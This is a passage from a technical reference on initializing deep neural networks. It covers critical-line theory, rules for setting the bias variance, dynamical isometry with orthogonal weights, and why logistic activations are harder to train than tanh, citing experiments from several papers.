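At 100 layers a typical pre-activation is about 0.3, which is small enough to keep erf nearly linear but large enough to preserve the signal. The bias variance σ_b² is only 0.0007, about a fiftieth of its value in the earlier erf examples. As the depth L grows, q falls only as 1/√L.

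Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) dismiss the initialization at σ_b = 0, the end of the critical line, as impractical because q* = 0. But Combette and colleagues showed that correlations survive there. Because q falls as 1/l, each layer changes the correlation by an amount of order q², or 1/l², and the sum of these changes over all layers is finite. This requires φ″(0) = 0, which holds for odd functions such as tanh and erf. Otherwise the change per layer is of order q, or 1/l, and the sum diverges.

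It is less clear whether such a small signal is good for training. Caesar trained tanh networks of width 64, initialized with σ_w² = 1 and no random biases, and they averaged 94.4% test accuracy on MNIST with 32 layers but only 71.3% with 96. The 96-layer networks were deeper than they were wide, so the result does not bear directly on the infinite-width prediction.

### Training at 200 layers

In the largest experiment in the 2019 paper, Hayou and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons for 100 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 images. They searched learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² in tenfold steps and found that about 10⁻³ was nearly optimal up to 150 layers and 10⁻⁴ beyond. They compared three settings: initialization on the critical line, the same initialization with batch normalization after every layer, and initialization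 in the ordered phase at (σ_b, σ_w) = (1, 1). Batch normalization shifts and rescales each neuron's values to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. The test accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| | MNIST, critical | MNIST, with batch norm. | MNIST, ordered | CIFAR-10, critical | CIFAR-10, with batch norm. | CIFAR-10, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
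| ReLU | 93.6 | 93.1 | 10.1 | 36.6 | 35.9 | 9.9 |
| ELU | 97.6 | 93.4 | 10.1 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 10.1 |
| tanh | 97.2 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 44.1 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

A 200-layer tanh network reached 97.2% accuracy on MNIST without normalization layers or residual connections, and it beat the ReLU network of the same size. Researchers before 2006 mostly failed to train networks of this kind. Chance accuracy is 10% on both datasets.

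#### The ordered baseline

The ordered networks used as the baseline start extremely far from the critical line. For the erf function, σ_w² = σ_b² = 1 gives q ≈ 1.5, χ1 ≈ 0.42 and ξ_c ≈ 1.15 layers. The 6ξ_c rule predicts a trainable depth of about 7 layers, and the more generous rule of Huang and colleagues predicts about 14. After about 40 layers, the pre-activations of any two images agree to seven digits, which is all that single-precision arithmetic can store, so no optimiser could have trained such a network at 200 layers. Its failure confirms that a very deep network cannot start just anywhere, but it doesn't show how close to the line the network has to start. The maps of Schoenholz and colleagues, which use a finer grid of weight variances, are better evidence on that point.

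#### Smooth functions against ReLU

The smooth functions' advantage over ReLU agrees with the derived rates and was largest early in training. After 10 epochs on MNIST, the ELU networks reached 96.1% accuracy, the tanh networks 89.8% and the ReLU networks 66.8%. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, tanh was ahead of ReLU by about 8 percentage points. The ordering on MNIST was the same with the RMSProp optimiser, so it does not depend on plain gradient descent.

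But the rate at which correlations converge cannot be the only cause, since ELU learned faster than tanh although the rate is 1/l for both. Hayou and colleagues suggest that saturation slows learning with tanh. In another run at the same depth, they trained networks with the function x + 0.5 tanh(x), which has a bounded curved part but never flattens. These networks did about as well as those with ELU and better than those with tanh.

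#### Why batch normalization hurt tanh

Batch normalization lowered the accuracy of every network, slightly for ReLU and catastrophically for tanh. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau attribute this to the learned scales and shifts, which change at the first training step and invalidate the calculation for gradients. This applies to all three activation functions, so it does not explain why only tanh collapsed.

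The variance is a more specific candidate explanation. With its usual starting values, batch normalization sets the variance of every pre-activation to 1, whatever the weight and bias variances are. This is harmless for ReLU, whose critical point does not depend on signal size. But a tanh network has q = 1 at only one point of its critical line, and everywhere else on the line normalization changes the mean squared slope for which σ_w² was chosen. ELU's critical point also depends on signal size, and ELU lost about 4 points on MNIST, so the variance can be only part of the explanation.

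#### Testing the rule for σ_b

Two experiments tested β_q ≈ L directly. In the first, Hayou and colleagues trained tanh networks with 30 to 90 layers from three points on the critical line, σ_b = 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. The smallest value did best, or nearly so, at every depth. The formula gives β_q of about 40, 7 and 2 for the three points (the paper gives about 50 for the first), so the rule predicts this result. But any rule that favours small bias variances in deep networks would also predict it.

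In the second experiment, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau trained tanh networks on MNIST for 100 epochs and searched for the best σ_b on a grid from 0.02 to 1 in steps of 0.02. The last column of the table gives the numerical solution of β_q = L for tanh.

| Depth | Best σ_b on the grid | σ_b from the rule, as published | σ_b from β_q = L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.062 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
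| 200 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

The best σ_b falls with depth, as the rule predicts, and is always within about one grid step of the predicted value. This is reasonable support for the trend but not for the constant, since a rule with β_q = L/2 or 2L would fit three points of this precision nearly as well. At 200 layers the best value is the smallest on the grid, so an even smaller σ_b might have done better. The paper's text also gives the middle depth as 100, while its table has 50. The formula gives 0.024 for 100 layers and 0.041 for 50.

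### Swish in 2018, tanh in 2019

The two papers reach different conclusions about sigmoidal functions. In 2018 Hayou and colleagues showed that tanh propagates correlations better than ReLU, but they advised against it for deep networks because they expected its gradients to vanish. They recommended Swish, x/(1+e^(−x)), instead. Its slope is close to 1 for large positive inputs, and they argued that it meets all the conditions of their main result.

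Their experiments seemed to support their analysis. They trained networks on MNIST with Adam, which rescales steps much as RMSProp does, at a learning rate of 0.001. Tanh learned faster than ReLU at 5 layers, but its accuracy stayed very low at 40 layers or more. With 40 layers of 60 neurons, Swish reached 97.1% and ReLU 91.5%, while with 10 layers of 20 neurons the two reached 96.3% and 96.0%.

The vanishing-gradient explanation conflicts with the theory. On the critical line χ1 = 1, so the mean squared gradient is the same in every layer, for tanh as for any other activation function. Even if gradients had been small, Adam's rescaling would largely have compensated. The learning rate is a more likely cause. For RMSProp at depths up to 200, the 2019 paper found a rate of 10⁻⁵ nearly optimal, a hundred times smaller than the rate that failed with Adam at 40 layers. With suitable rates, tanh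 networks trained at 200 layers under both optimisers. Huang and colleagues also found that the best rate falls in proportion to the depth.

The 2019 paper also weakened the case for Swish, because it ruled out critical points with a small positive σ_b. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau had noticed in 2018 that the slope of Swish's variance map at the required steady value exceeds 1 by about 0.01, but they treated the variance as approximately stable. Without small values of σ_b, Swish cannot make β_q arbitrarily large as tanh can, although its correlations still approach 1 at the slower rate of 1/l.

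Swish has another disadvantage for small signals. Its second derivative at zero is 1/2, so β_q grows only as 2/q when q is small, while for tanh it grows as 1/(2q²). To test whether this matters, Hayou and colleagues added the term (e^(−x²) − 1)/4, which cancels the second derivative at zero. At 70 layers on MNIST, networks with the modified function trained better than those with the original, especially in the first epochs. Any odd sigmoidal function already has a second derivative of zero there. Reshaping an activation function to increase β_q later became a separate method.

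### Too far along the line: saturation

The rule β_q ≈ L favours the lower part of the critical line. At the other end, where both variances are large, the units of a tanh network saturate. Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023), in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, asked where saturation begins to hurt. When q is small, the activations of a layer cluster around zero, and when q is large, they pile up near −1 and +1. In between, they spread almost evenly over the whole range. Bukva and colleagues measured the evenness by the relative entropy between the uniform distribution on (−1, 1) and the distribution of the activations, a quantity that is zero only if the two coincide. For tanh it equals

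½ ln(8πq) + π²/(24q) − 2,

which is smallest at q = π²/12 ≈ 0.82. The settings with this signal variance form a straight line in the plane of the two variances, σ_b² = 0.822 − 0.359 σ_w². It crosses the critical line at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (2.00, 0.104).

They then trained 100-layer tanh networks initialised at points along the critical line. The networks had 784 neurons per layer for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10, whose images they converted to greyscale. On MNIST, networks started anywhere between the nearly linear end and the crossing did equally well after a fixed number of epochs. At a learning rate of about 10⁻³, accuracy dropped sharply beyond σ_w² ≈ 2.5. With smaller learning rates the drop moved to larger weight variances, in some cases up to ten times the value at the crossing. On CIFAR-10 the decline was much more gradual.

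Saturation therefore slows the training of these networks, and how far along the line they can start depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. The even spread itself did not help, since less evenly spread networks to the left of the crossing trained just as well.

#### Saturation or compression?

Bukva and colleagues attribute the drop to vanishing slopes in the saturated neurons. On the critical line, however, the larger weights exactly compensate for the smaller mean squared slope, so the gradient keeps its average size at any q. At large q, it passes mainly through the minority of neurons whose pre-activations are near zero.

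β_q also falls along the line, to about 4 at the crossing and 2 at σ_w² = 2.5, so correlations collapse faster as well. The experiment cannot fully separate these two effects, but the flat stretch is informative. Over that stretch, L/β_q rises from a few units to several dozen without any loss of accuracy, so a breach of the rule β_q ≈ L does not by itself ruin the final accuracy on MNIST. Hayou and colleagues mainly claimed that a well-chosen point speeds up training, and accuracy after 30 or 100 epochs may be too coarse a measure to reveal that.

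Two further tests support saturation as a cause, though both are small. Swish does not saturate for positive inputs, and Swish networks with 40 layers showed no decline along their critical line for σ_w² between 1.97 and 3.4. However, these networks were less than half as deep as the tanh networks, and the range of σ_w² was narrow. Bukva and colleagues also trained networks with one or two hidden layers of only 8 neurons, too shallow for order or chaos to matter. Accuracy stayed constant up to a threshold in the weight variance and then declined about linearly. The threshold fell as the bias variance grew, as the theory of saturation predicts, but with one hidden layer it was about twice as large as predicted.

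#### The ratio of depth to β_q

Later work also uses the ratio L/β_q to decide where on the line a network should start. In the analysis by Tamai and colleagues, this ratio controls the neural tangent kernel. A measurement by Caesar suggests β_q ≈ L/2, the same rule with a different constant.

The ratio may also explain part of the failure that Ghavasieh and colleagues saw on the critical line. At their bias variance of 0.006, β_q is about 23, one-thirteenth of their networks' depth. Under the rule, the bias variance should have been near 0.0001. But the ratio doesn't explain why their results conflict with those of Schoenholz and colleagues, whose networks trained at a similar depth with a β_q of only about 6.

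## Dynamical isometry: why orthogonal weights suit sigmoidal networks

At every point on the critical line, the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian, χ1^L, equals 1. This is an average over directions, so the Jacobians of two networks on the critical line can still stretch or shrink individual directions by very different amounts.

### What an average of 1 can hide

Suppose a Jacobian has only two singular values, 1.4 and 0.2. Their squares, 1.96 and 0.04, average 1, but an error along one direction grows by 40% and an error along the other shrinks by 80%. This difference slows learning. If the layers above stay fixed and act linearly, updates to the lowest layer reduce the two components of the output error at rates proportional to 1.96 and 0.04. The learning rate must be small enough to keep the faster component from overshooting, so the slower one needs about 49 times as many steps.

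A stricter requirement is that all singular values be close to 1. The network then nearly preserves the length of every error signal and the angle between any two. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli named this condition dynamical isometry in a 2014 paper on deep linear networks, which have no activation function. They found that when a linear network satisfies it, the number of epochs needed for training does not depend on depth.

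In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli asked which nonlinear networks can satisfy the condition. They calculated the full distribution of singular values in the infinite-width limit for two kinds of random weights.

### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. Orthogonal initialisation sets each weight matrix to σ_w times a random orthogonal matrix, so that WᵀW = σ_w² I, where I is the identity matrix. One way to generate the random orthogonal matrix is to fill a matrix with independent Gaussian numbers, make its columns perpendicular one after another, and rescale each to length 1. Each weight still has variance σ_w²/N, but the weights are no longer independent because the columns must be perpendicular.

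The squared singular values of an orthogonal matrix scaled by σ_w all equal σ_w². Those of a wide Gaussian matrix also average σ_w², but they spread from 0 to 4σ_w², with variance σ_w⁴. A single Gaussian layer therefore stretches some directions by a factor of nearly 2σ_w and shrinks others almost to zero.

Switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights doesn't change the mean-field theory. A random orthogonal matrix turns the activations of the layer below into a randomly oriented vector of fixed length, whose entries are almost Gaussian in high dimensions. Huang, Du and Xu (2020) proved in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization* that the pre-activations have the same Gaussian limit and follow the same covariance recursion for both kinds of weights. So q*, χ1, the critical line and β_q are the same, and comparing the two at very large width isolates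 the effect of the singular values.

### How the spread adds up over layers

Written out, the Jacobian is

J = D^L W^L ⋯ D^1 W^1,

with the slopes of each layer in D^l. Its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. One cannot simply multiply the eigenvalues of the layers, because the directions that one layer stretches most are generally not those that the next layer stretches most. Free probability, a theory of large random matrices, covers the case in which these directions are randomly oriented relative to one another. It calls such matrices freely independent.

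Its main tool here is the S-transform. Let m_k be the average of the k-th powers of a matrix's eigenvalues. Then define

M(z) = m_1/z + m_2/z² + …,  S(z) = (1+z)/(z M⁻¹(z)),

where M⁻¹ is the inverse function of M. If A and B are freely independent, the S-transform of AB is the product of their S-transforms. With a settled signal, all layers have the same statistics, so

S_JJᵀ(z) = [S_WWᵀ(z) · S_D²(z)]^L.

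Hard tanh and ReLU are the easiest cases, because their slope is always 0 or 1. Let p be the fraction of neurons in the linear range, where the slope is 1. The eigenvalues of D² are then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, a Bernoulli distribution. Every moment equals p, so M(z) = p/(z−1) and

S_D²(z) = (1+z)/(z+p).

S_WWᵀ is 1/σ_w² for orthogonal weights and 1/(σ_w²(1+z)) for Gaussian weights. Reversing the steps gives the distribution of singular values, which closely matched simulations of networks with 1,000 neurons per layer.

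The variance of the eigenvalues takes less work. Near z = 0,

S(z) ≈ (1 − Vz)/m_1,  V = m_2/m_1² − 1,

where V is the variance of the eigenvalues divided by the square of their mean. When S-transforms multiply, these relative variances add. Gaussian weights contribute 1 per layer and orthogonal weights contribute 0. The slopes contribute (p − p²)/p² = (1−p)/p per layer. On the critical line the mean eigenvalue is 1, so V is the variance itself:

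- Gaussian weights: L + L(1−p)/p = L/p;
- orthogonal weights: L(1−p)/p.

With Gaussian weights, the variance of the Jacobian's squared singular values is at least L for any activation function, so no deep network with these weights achieves isometry. Orthogonal weights add no variance of their own, so all of it comes from the slopes of the activation function.

The calculation assumes that the factors are freely independent, an assumption similar to gradient independence. This is not obvious, because the slopes in D^l depend on the weights of the layers below. Yang's 2019 paper and *Tensor Programs III* justify the assumption for Gaussian weights, and *Almost Sure Asymptotic Freeness of Neural Network Jacobian with Orthogonal Weights* (2019) justifies it for orthogonal weights.

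### One hundred layers of ReLU and hard tanh

In a ReLU network, half of the neurons are in the linear range at any signal size, so p is fixed at 1/2. For hard tanh, p = erf(1/√(2q*)), the share of a Gaussian with variance q* that lies between −1 and 1. This share approaches 1 as (σ_w², σ_b²) moves along the critical line towards (1, 0). The table gives results for 100 layers, with hard tanh at q* = 0.15, where p = 0.99.

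| Network | Weights | Eigenvalue variance | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, p = 0.5 | Gaussian | 200 | 23 |
| ReLU, p = 0.5 | orthogonal | 100 | 16 |
| hard tanh, p = 0.99 | Gaussian | 101 | 17 |
| hard tanh, p = 0.99 | orthogonal | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Changing only the weights or only the activation function halves the variance. Changing both reduces it by a factor of 200.

ReLU cannot do better because half of the slopes in every layer are zero, so at least half of the Jacobian's singular values are zero, whatever the weights. Before 2017, researchers had reported mixed results from orthogonal weights in nonlinear networks. This may be because, according to the formulas, orthogonal weights remove only part of the spread in the singular values when p is well below 1.

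For hard tanh, the 2017 paper chooses q* so that p ≈ 1 − 1/L, which keeps the variance near 1 at any depth. The signal does not have to become very small, because the tails of a Gaussian thin out quickly. At 100 layers, q* = 0.15, with σ_w² ≈ 1.01 and σ_b² ≈ 0.0012. At 10,000 layers, q* is still about 0.066.

### Smooth functions and the link to β_q

The slope of tanh varies continuously, so the relative variance of φ′² replaces (1−p)/p. For small signals, φ′(x)² ≈ 1 − 2x², which has a variance of about 8q². An orthogonal tanh network on the critical line therefore has an eigenvalue variance of about 8q²L. At 100 layers, keeping this variance at 1 requires q ≈ 0.035, a smaller signal than hard tanh requires.

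Since β_q ≈ 1/(2q²) for tanh at small q, the eigenvalue variance is about 4L/β_q. This estimate of the variance holds for any smooth odd sigmoidal function when q is small. The ratio L/β_q therefore determines both how much of the correlation between inputs survives and how far an orthogonal network is from isometry. If the bias variance follows Hayou and colleagues' rule β_q ≈ L, the eigenvalue variance of an orthogonal network stays near 4 at every depth. For the erf network with 100 layers and q = 0.104, the exact variance is 3.2, and Gaussian weights would add 100 to it.

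Pennington and colleagues showed in 2018 that, for several activation functions, the distribution of singular values approaches a limit concentrated around 1 as depth goes to infinity. This requires moving the network down the critical line as it gets deeper.

The end of the line, (1, 0), is an exception. There the signal fades as 1/(2l), and Combette and colleagues showed that the mean squared singular value falls as 1/L, so even orthogonal weights do not give isometry. But the slopes add a relative variance of 8q², or about 2/l², at layer l, and these contributions have a finite sum. So with orthogonal weights all the singular values shrink together, while with Gaussian weights their relative spread grows as √L. Combette and colleagues found that this uniform shrinkage does not spoil the conditioning of the neural tangent kernel, which sets the speed of training in very wide networks.

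### Training 200 layers with four optimisers

To test whether isometry matters in practice, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10. They compared three settings on or very near the critical line, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights:

- tanh with σ_w² = 1.05 and σ_b² = 2.01 × 10⁻⁵;
- tanh with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.104;
- ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 2.01 × 10⁻⁵.

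The additive formula predicts these eigenvalue variances for a settled signal.

| | Orthogonal | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1.05 | about 1 | about 200 |
| tanh, σ_w² = 2 | about 100 | about 300 |
| ReLU | 200 | 400 |

They trained each network for 100,000 steps with plain stochastic gradient descent, with momentum (which averages successive gradients), with RMSProp and with Adam, and averaged the results over 30 random starts. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate in steps of about 26%. This search was much finer than those of Schoenholz and colleagues or Hayou and colleagues, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the differences.

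The orthogonal tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05 learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than the slowest ReLU network. Orthogonal weights clearly outperformed Gaussian ones at this setting but made little difference at the other two settings. The ranking was the same under all four optimisers. At σ_w² = 1.05, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights affected learning speed much more than the choice of optimiser.

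The comparison between activation functions is weaker evidence for isometry than the comparison between weights. The tanh network has a β_q of over 700 at σ_w² = 1.05 but only about 4 at σ_w² = 2, so the faster network also preserved correlations far better. The mean-field quantities are all equal for Gaussian and orthogonal weights, but another difference remains because the networks were only twice as wide as they were deep. At that width, Gaussian weights also add random fluctuations that orthogonal weights largely avoid.

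Isometry is not necessary for training at this depth. The 200-layer tanh networks of Hayou and colleagues trained well on MNIST with Gaussian weights, which give an eigenvalue variance of at least 200 at that depth. In the 2017 experiments, isometry mainly made training faster.

#### Training time and the best signal size

Further runs measured how many steps orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach 25% accuracy. With q* fixed at 0.025, the best learning rate again fell as 1/L, while training time grew only as √L. The training time of orthogonal linear networks does not depend on depth. At 200 layers, a smaller q* allowed a larger learning rate and faster training. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on this task, so these measurements describe only early training.

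Over longer runs, networks that started from a small but non-zero q*, rather than the smallest, learned fastest and had the highest test accuracy. Isometry persisted for some time after training began, and it lasted longest in these networks. Hayou and colleagues' rule for the bias variance leads to a similar compromise.

### Ten thousand convolutional layers

In 2018, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues trained tanh convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers, without batch normalization or residual connections (*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*). The deepest reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs needed for training did not depend on depth.

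The weight matrix of a convolutional layer has a special structure, so making it orthogonal requires its own method. The first method tried was to spread the weights evenly over the filter. A 4,000-layer network initialized this way passed 60% test accuracy on MNIST after one epoch and reached 95% after about seven. The same network with Gaussian weights of equal variance was still below 60% after about 60 epochs.

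With evenly spread orthogonal filters, networks thousands of layers deep fit the CIFAR-10 training data perfectly, but test accuracy fell with depth, to about 70% at 2,048 layers. Each layer averages over neighbouring positions, so after many layers only the parts of the signal that are uniform across the image survive. To fix this, Xiao and colleagues put a random orthogonal matrix at the centre of each filter and zeros everywhere else, a method they call Delta-Orthogonal initialisation. Before training, each layer acts on every position separately, like a fully connected layer. This method made the 10,000-layer results possible.

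These networks had 128 channels, so the deepest was almost 80 times as deep as it was wide. The mean-field theory would be useless at that ratio for Gaussian weights. Test accuracy stopped improving beyond some tens or hundreds of layers. The 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low partly because early layers shrank the images to save computation. A 50-layer network without this step reached 89.9%.

### What orthogonal weights are good for

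There are proofs that orthogonal weights speed up training in linear networks. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) showed in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* that with orthogonal initial weights, gradient descent converges efficiently once the width exceeds a bound that does not depend on depth. With the best learning rate, the loss shrinks by a constant fraction at each step, as in ordinary linear regression. They prove by induction that all products of consecutive weight matrices stay within about 10% of isometry throughout training.

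With Gaussian weights, the width has to grow almost in proportion to the depth. If it doesn't, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss barely moves for a number of steps that grows exponentially with a power of the depth. When Hu and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 700 layers, the width needed for training was nearly constant across depths with orthogonal weights and proportional to depth with Gaussian weights.

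They argue that the benefit in nonlinear networks probably has the same source, because isometry requires the network to be nearly linear at the start of training. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the benefit remains once training has moved the neurons into the curved part of the activation function.

A second objection is that orthogonal weights cannot speed up training at infinite width. Huang, Du and Xu proved that in this limit the neural tangent kernel, which determines how the outputs change during training, is the same for Gaussian and orthogonal weights and stays constant throughout training for both. In their experiments, tanh networks with 5 layers of 800 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 at a small learning rate, learned equally fast with either kind of weights, and so did ReLU networks with 9 layers of 1,600 neurons on MNIST.

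This is consistent with the calculation of the Jacobian's spectrum, which is also exact at infinite width, because the two assume different numbers of outputs. The variances L/p and L(1−p)/p describe a Jacobian with as many outputs as neurons per layer, while a classifier usually has far fewer, say ten. The weights of each output neuron define a random direction in the last hidden layer, and at infinite width each such direction averages over all the singular values. The ten outputs therefore receive equally strong corrections even if the hidden layers are badly conditioned. Combette and colleagues' formula multiplies the relative variance by the number of outputs divided by the width. For ten outputs and 200 Gaussian layers of 400 neurons, the result is about 5 instead of 200, and it vanishes as the width grows.

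Orthogonal weights still have an advantage at finite width. Huang, Du and Xu trained tanh networks with 50 to 200 layers at σ_w² = 1.05, the setting that had worked best in 2017. They found that orthogonal weights sped up training at large learning rates, and that the gap widened with depth. In a network with 100 layers of 400 neurons and a learning rate of 0.01, orthogonal weights also led to higher final test accuracy.

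Later research has focused on finite width. *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights* (2023) measured how much the kernel and its changes during training vary between random tanh networks. These variations grew with depth for Gaussian weights and stayed roughly constant for orthogonal ones. The paper proposes this as a reason why orthogonal networks train faster and generalise better. Guillen and Gerken (2026), in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, derived layer-by-layer equations that reproduce this levelling-off, though their simulations used tanh networks only 50 neurons wide. The equations describe the statistics at the start of training and the first corrections to its course, but they do not prove faster convergence, which Hu and colleagues proved for linear networks.

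Others have asked whether a network needs full isometry. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) proposes a relaxed condition, motivated by experiments on MNIST with networks 64 neurons wide and 5 to 200 layers deep.

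## Why the logistic function is harder to train than tanh

Most of the results so far concern tanh, erf or hard tanh, which are all zero at the origin, whereas the logistic function equals 1/2 there. Glorot and Bengio called it unsuited to random initialization because of its mean value. Sansone (2017), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Standard Logistic Activations is Feasible*, also mentions its low slope at zero. The lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describe the reasons for tanh's advantage as "not quite clear". But the two functions differ only by shift and scale, so for wide random networks we can calculate the logistic function's disadvantage exactly.

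### A tanh network with a built-in bias

The following derivation, with the numbers computed from it, is this reference's own. It starts from the identity

logistic(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) tanh(x/2).

Insert this into the layer equation and write u = z/2 for half the pre-activation. Then

u_i^l = Σ_j (W_ij/4) tanh(u_j^(l−1)) + b_i/2 + (1/4) Σ_j W_ij.

This is a tanh layer whose weights are a quarter of the original ones. The last two terms do not depend on the input, so together they act as its bias. Even without random biases, every neuron receives a random constant, a quarter of the sum of its own weights. That constant is not independent of the weights, but tanh is odd, so the activations average to zero over a wide layer and the cross term vanishes. A logistic network therefore has the same forward recursion as a tanh network with

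- weight variance σ_w²/16;
- bias variance σ_w²/16 + σ_b²/4.

Halving every pre-activation doesn't change correlations or ratios of distances, so χ1, ξ_c and β_q are the same in the logistic network and its equivalent tanh network. Because the logistic function has a low slope, the equivalent tanh network has only 1/16 of the logistic network's weight variance. Because the logistic function has a mean of 1/2, the tanh network's bias variance is at least as large as its weight variance. The next table shows the result for logistic networks without random biases.

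| σ_w² | Both variances of the equivalent tanh network | q* | χ1 | ξ_c (layers) | 6ξ_c (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.020 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.26 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 21 | 0.71 | 2.9 | 17 |
| 103 | 6.4 | 46 | 1 | infinite | no limit |

The LeCun and Glorot rules set σ_w² = 1. This puts a tanh network at the end of its critical line, but it puts a logistic network so deep in the ordered phase that each layer divides the squared distance between two inputs by 18. The 6ξ_c rule then gives a maximum trainable depth of about two layers. After about 12 layers, the pre-activations of any two inputs are identical in single precision.

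In the row for σ_w² = 16, the larger weights exactly offset the low slope. The equivalent tanh network has weight and bias variances of 1. Hayou and colleagues used this ordered setting as a baseline, and their 200-layer network stayed at chance accuracy.

The first row uses the standard initialization from Glorot and Bengio's experiments. With five hidden layers, the correlation between any two inputs in the top layer is within a millionth of 1. This supports their guess that the top layer initially carries no useful information. A tanh network with the same weights also shrinks its signals, but it roughly preserves their correlations if it has no biases.

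### A check against measured gradients

In *Successfully and Efficiently Training Deep Multi-layer Perceptrons with Logistic Activation Function*, Yilmaz and Poli (2022) measured initial gradients in logistic networks with 10 hidden layers of 10 neurons on a small dataset of iris flowers. They tried three zero-mean initializations, with weight variances of 0.01, 1/n (the Glorot rule) and 12.96/n (Kumar's rule), where n is the width, and gave the biases the same variance as the weights. The table compares the ratio of the largest to the smallest layer gradient with χ1^(−9/2), the predicted ratio for nine steps back from the last hidden layer.

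| Weight variance | χ1 | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 9 × 10⁹ | about 10¹⁰ |
| 1/n | 0.054 | 5 × 10⁵ | about 10⁶ |
| 12.96/n | 0.32 | 170 | about 400 |

The predictions are within a factor of three of the measurements, although the theory assumes infinite width and these layers had ten neurons.

### A critical line that starts at 103

A logistic network is critical when the tanh network it reduces to is critical. Without random biases, that tanh network has equal weight and bias variances. The tanh critical line has exactly one such point, where both variances are about 6.4, so the critical weight variance of the logistic network is 16 times this value, or about 103. Random biases only increase it. A logistic network therefore has a critical line in the sense of Hayou and colleagues, but the whole line lies where the neurons saturate. At its lower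 end, a typical pre-activation has a magnitude of nearly 7, and about two thirds of the neurons output less than 0.05 or more than 0.95.

For the logistic function, the constant β_q is only about 0.22. After 50 layers, the formula β_q/l gives a gap of 0.0045 between the correlation of two inputs and 1, less than half the gap of 0.011 in a critical ReLU network. Because β_q is less than 1, no network with at least one layer can satisfy the rule β_q ≈ L.

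In *A Mean-Field Theory of Training Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 student project for a Stanford computer vision course, Pabari and Zhou found the same threshold by a different method. They solved the two critical equations for the logistic function numerically and obtained 103.05 for zero bias variance. They also trained logistic networks of width 300 on MNIST for one epoch, with a bias variance of 0.09 and a learning rate of 0.001, and accuracy was barely above 10%. They concluded that the mean-field framework does not extend to the logistic function and that the required weights are too large to be useful.

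The first conclusion doesn't follow, because the same framework predicts that logistic networks fail at ordinary weight variances. The second is doubtful. At width 300, a weight variance of 103/N gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.6, which is large but not unreasonable. Bukva and colleagues found that tanh networks far along the critical line could still train when the learning rate was small, and one epoch at a single rate does not test that.

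### Two definitions of criticality

In the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin list the logistic function under "no criticality" and advise against using it. Their calculation agrees with the one above, but they define criticality more strictly.

They track two kinds of small difference between inputs. The perpendicular susceptibility χ⊥ describes the difference between two inputs of equal size, and it equals χ1. The parallel susceptibility χ∥ describes a difference in size, and it equals the slope F′(q*) of the variance map. They require both susceptibilities to equal 1, so that neither kind of difference grows or shrinks exponentially. Hayou and colleagues require only χ1 = 1 and a common limit for the variance.

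For tanh, F′(q*) is below χ1 at every positive q*, so the stricter definition leaves only the end of the line, (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0). For the logistic function, the two susceptibilities agree only as q* tends to 0. There the critical equations give a weight variance of 16 and a bias variance of

−(φ(0)/φ′(0))² = −(0.5/0.25)² = −4,

which is impossible. The reduction gives the same result: an equivalent bias variance of 16/16 + σ_b²/4 is zero only if σ_b² = −4. The negative number is the amount by which one would have to cancel the built-in bias. At the point σ_w² = 103, χ1 is 1 but χ∥ is only about 0.06, so differences in size vanish almost at once.

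Roberts, Yaida and Hanin infer that criticality seems to require φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) ≠ 0. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) also uses the two-part definition and treats these conditions as standard for a steady value at zero variance.

A network can be trained without meeting the stricter definition. Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks with hundreds of layers at a bias variance of 0.05, where χ∥ is well below 1. The logistic function is difficult to train because of the position of its critical line. Its built-in bias causes both that position and the absence of a point with χ∥ = 1.

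### Centring and rescaling

Subtracting 1/2 from the logistic function leaves (1/2) tanh(x/2), which Roberts, Yaida and Hanin note does have a critical initialization. By the reduction, the equivalent tanh network then has bias variance σ_b²/4, without the contribution from the offset of 1/2. Every tanh setting carries over after multiplying its weight variance by 16 and its bias variance by 4. For example, the critical tanh point (1.95, 0.09) becomes (31.2, 0.36).

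Neither change is enough alone. Without random biases, χ1 is

- 0.056 for the logistic function with σ_w² = 1;
- 0.0625 after centring alone;
- 0.40 with σ_w² = 16 and no centring;
- 1 with both.

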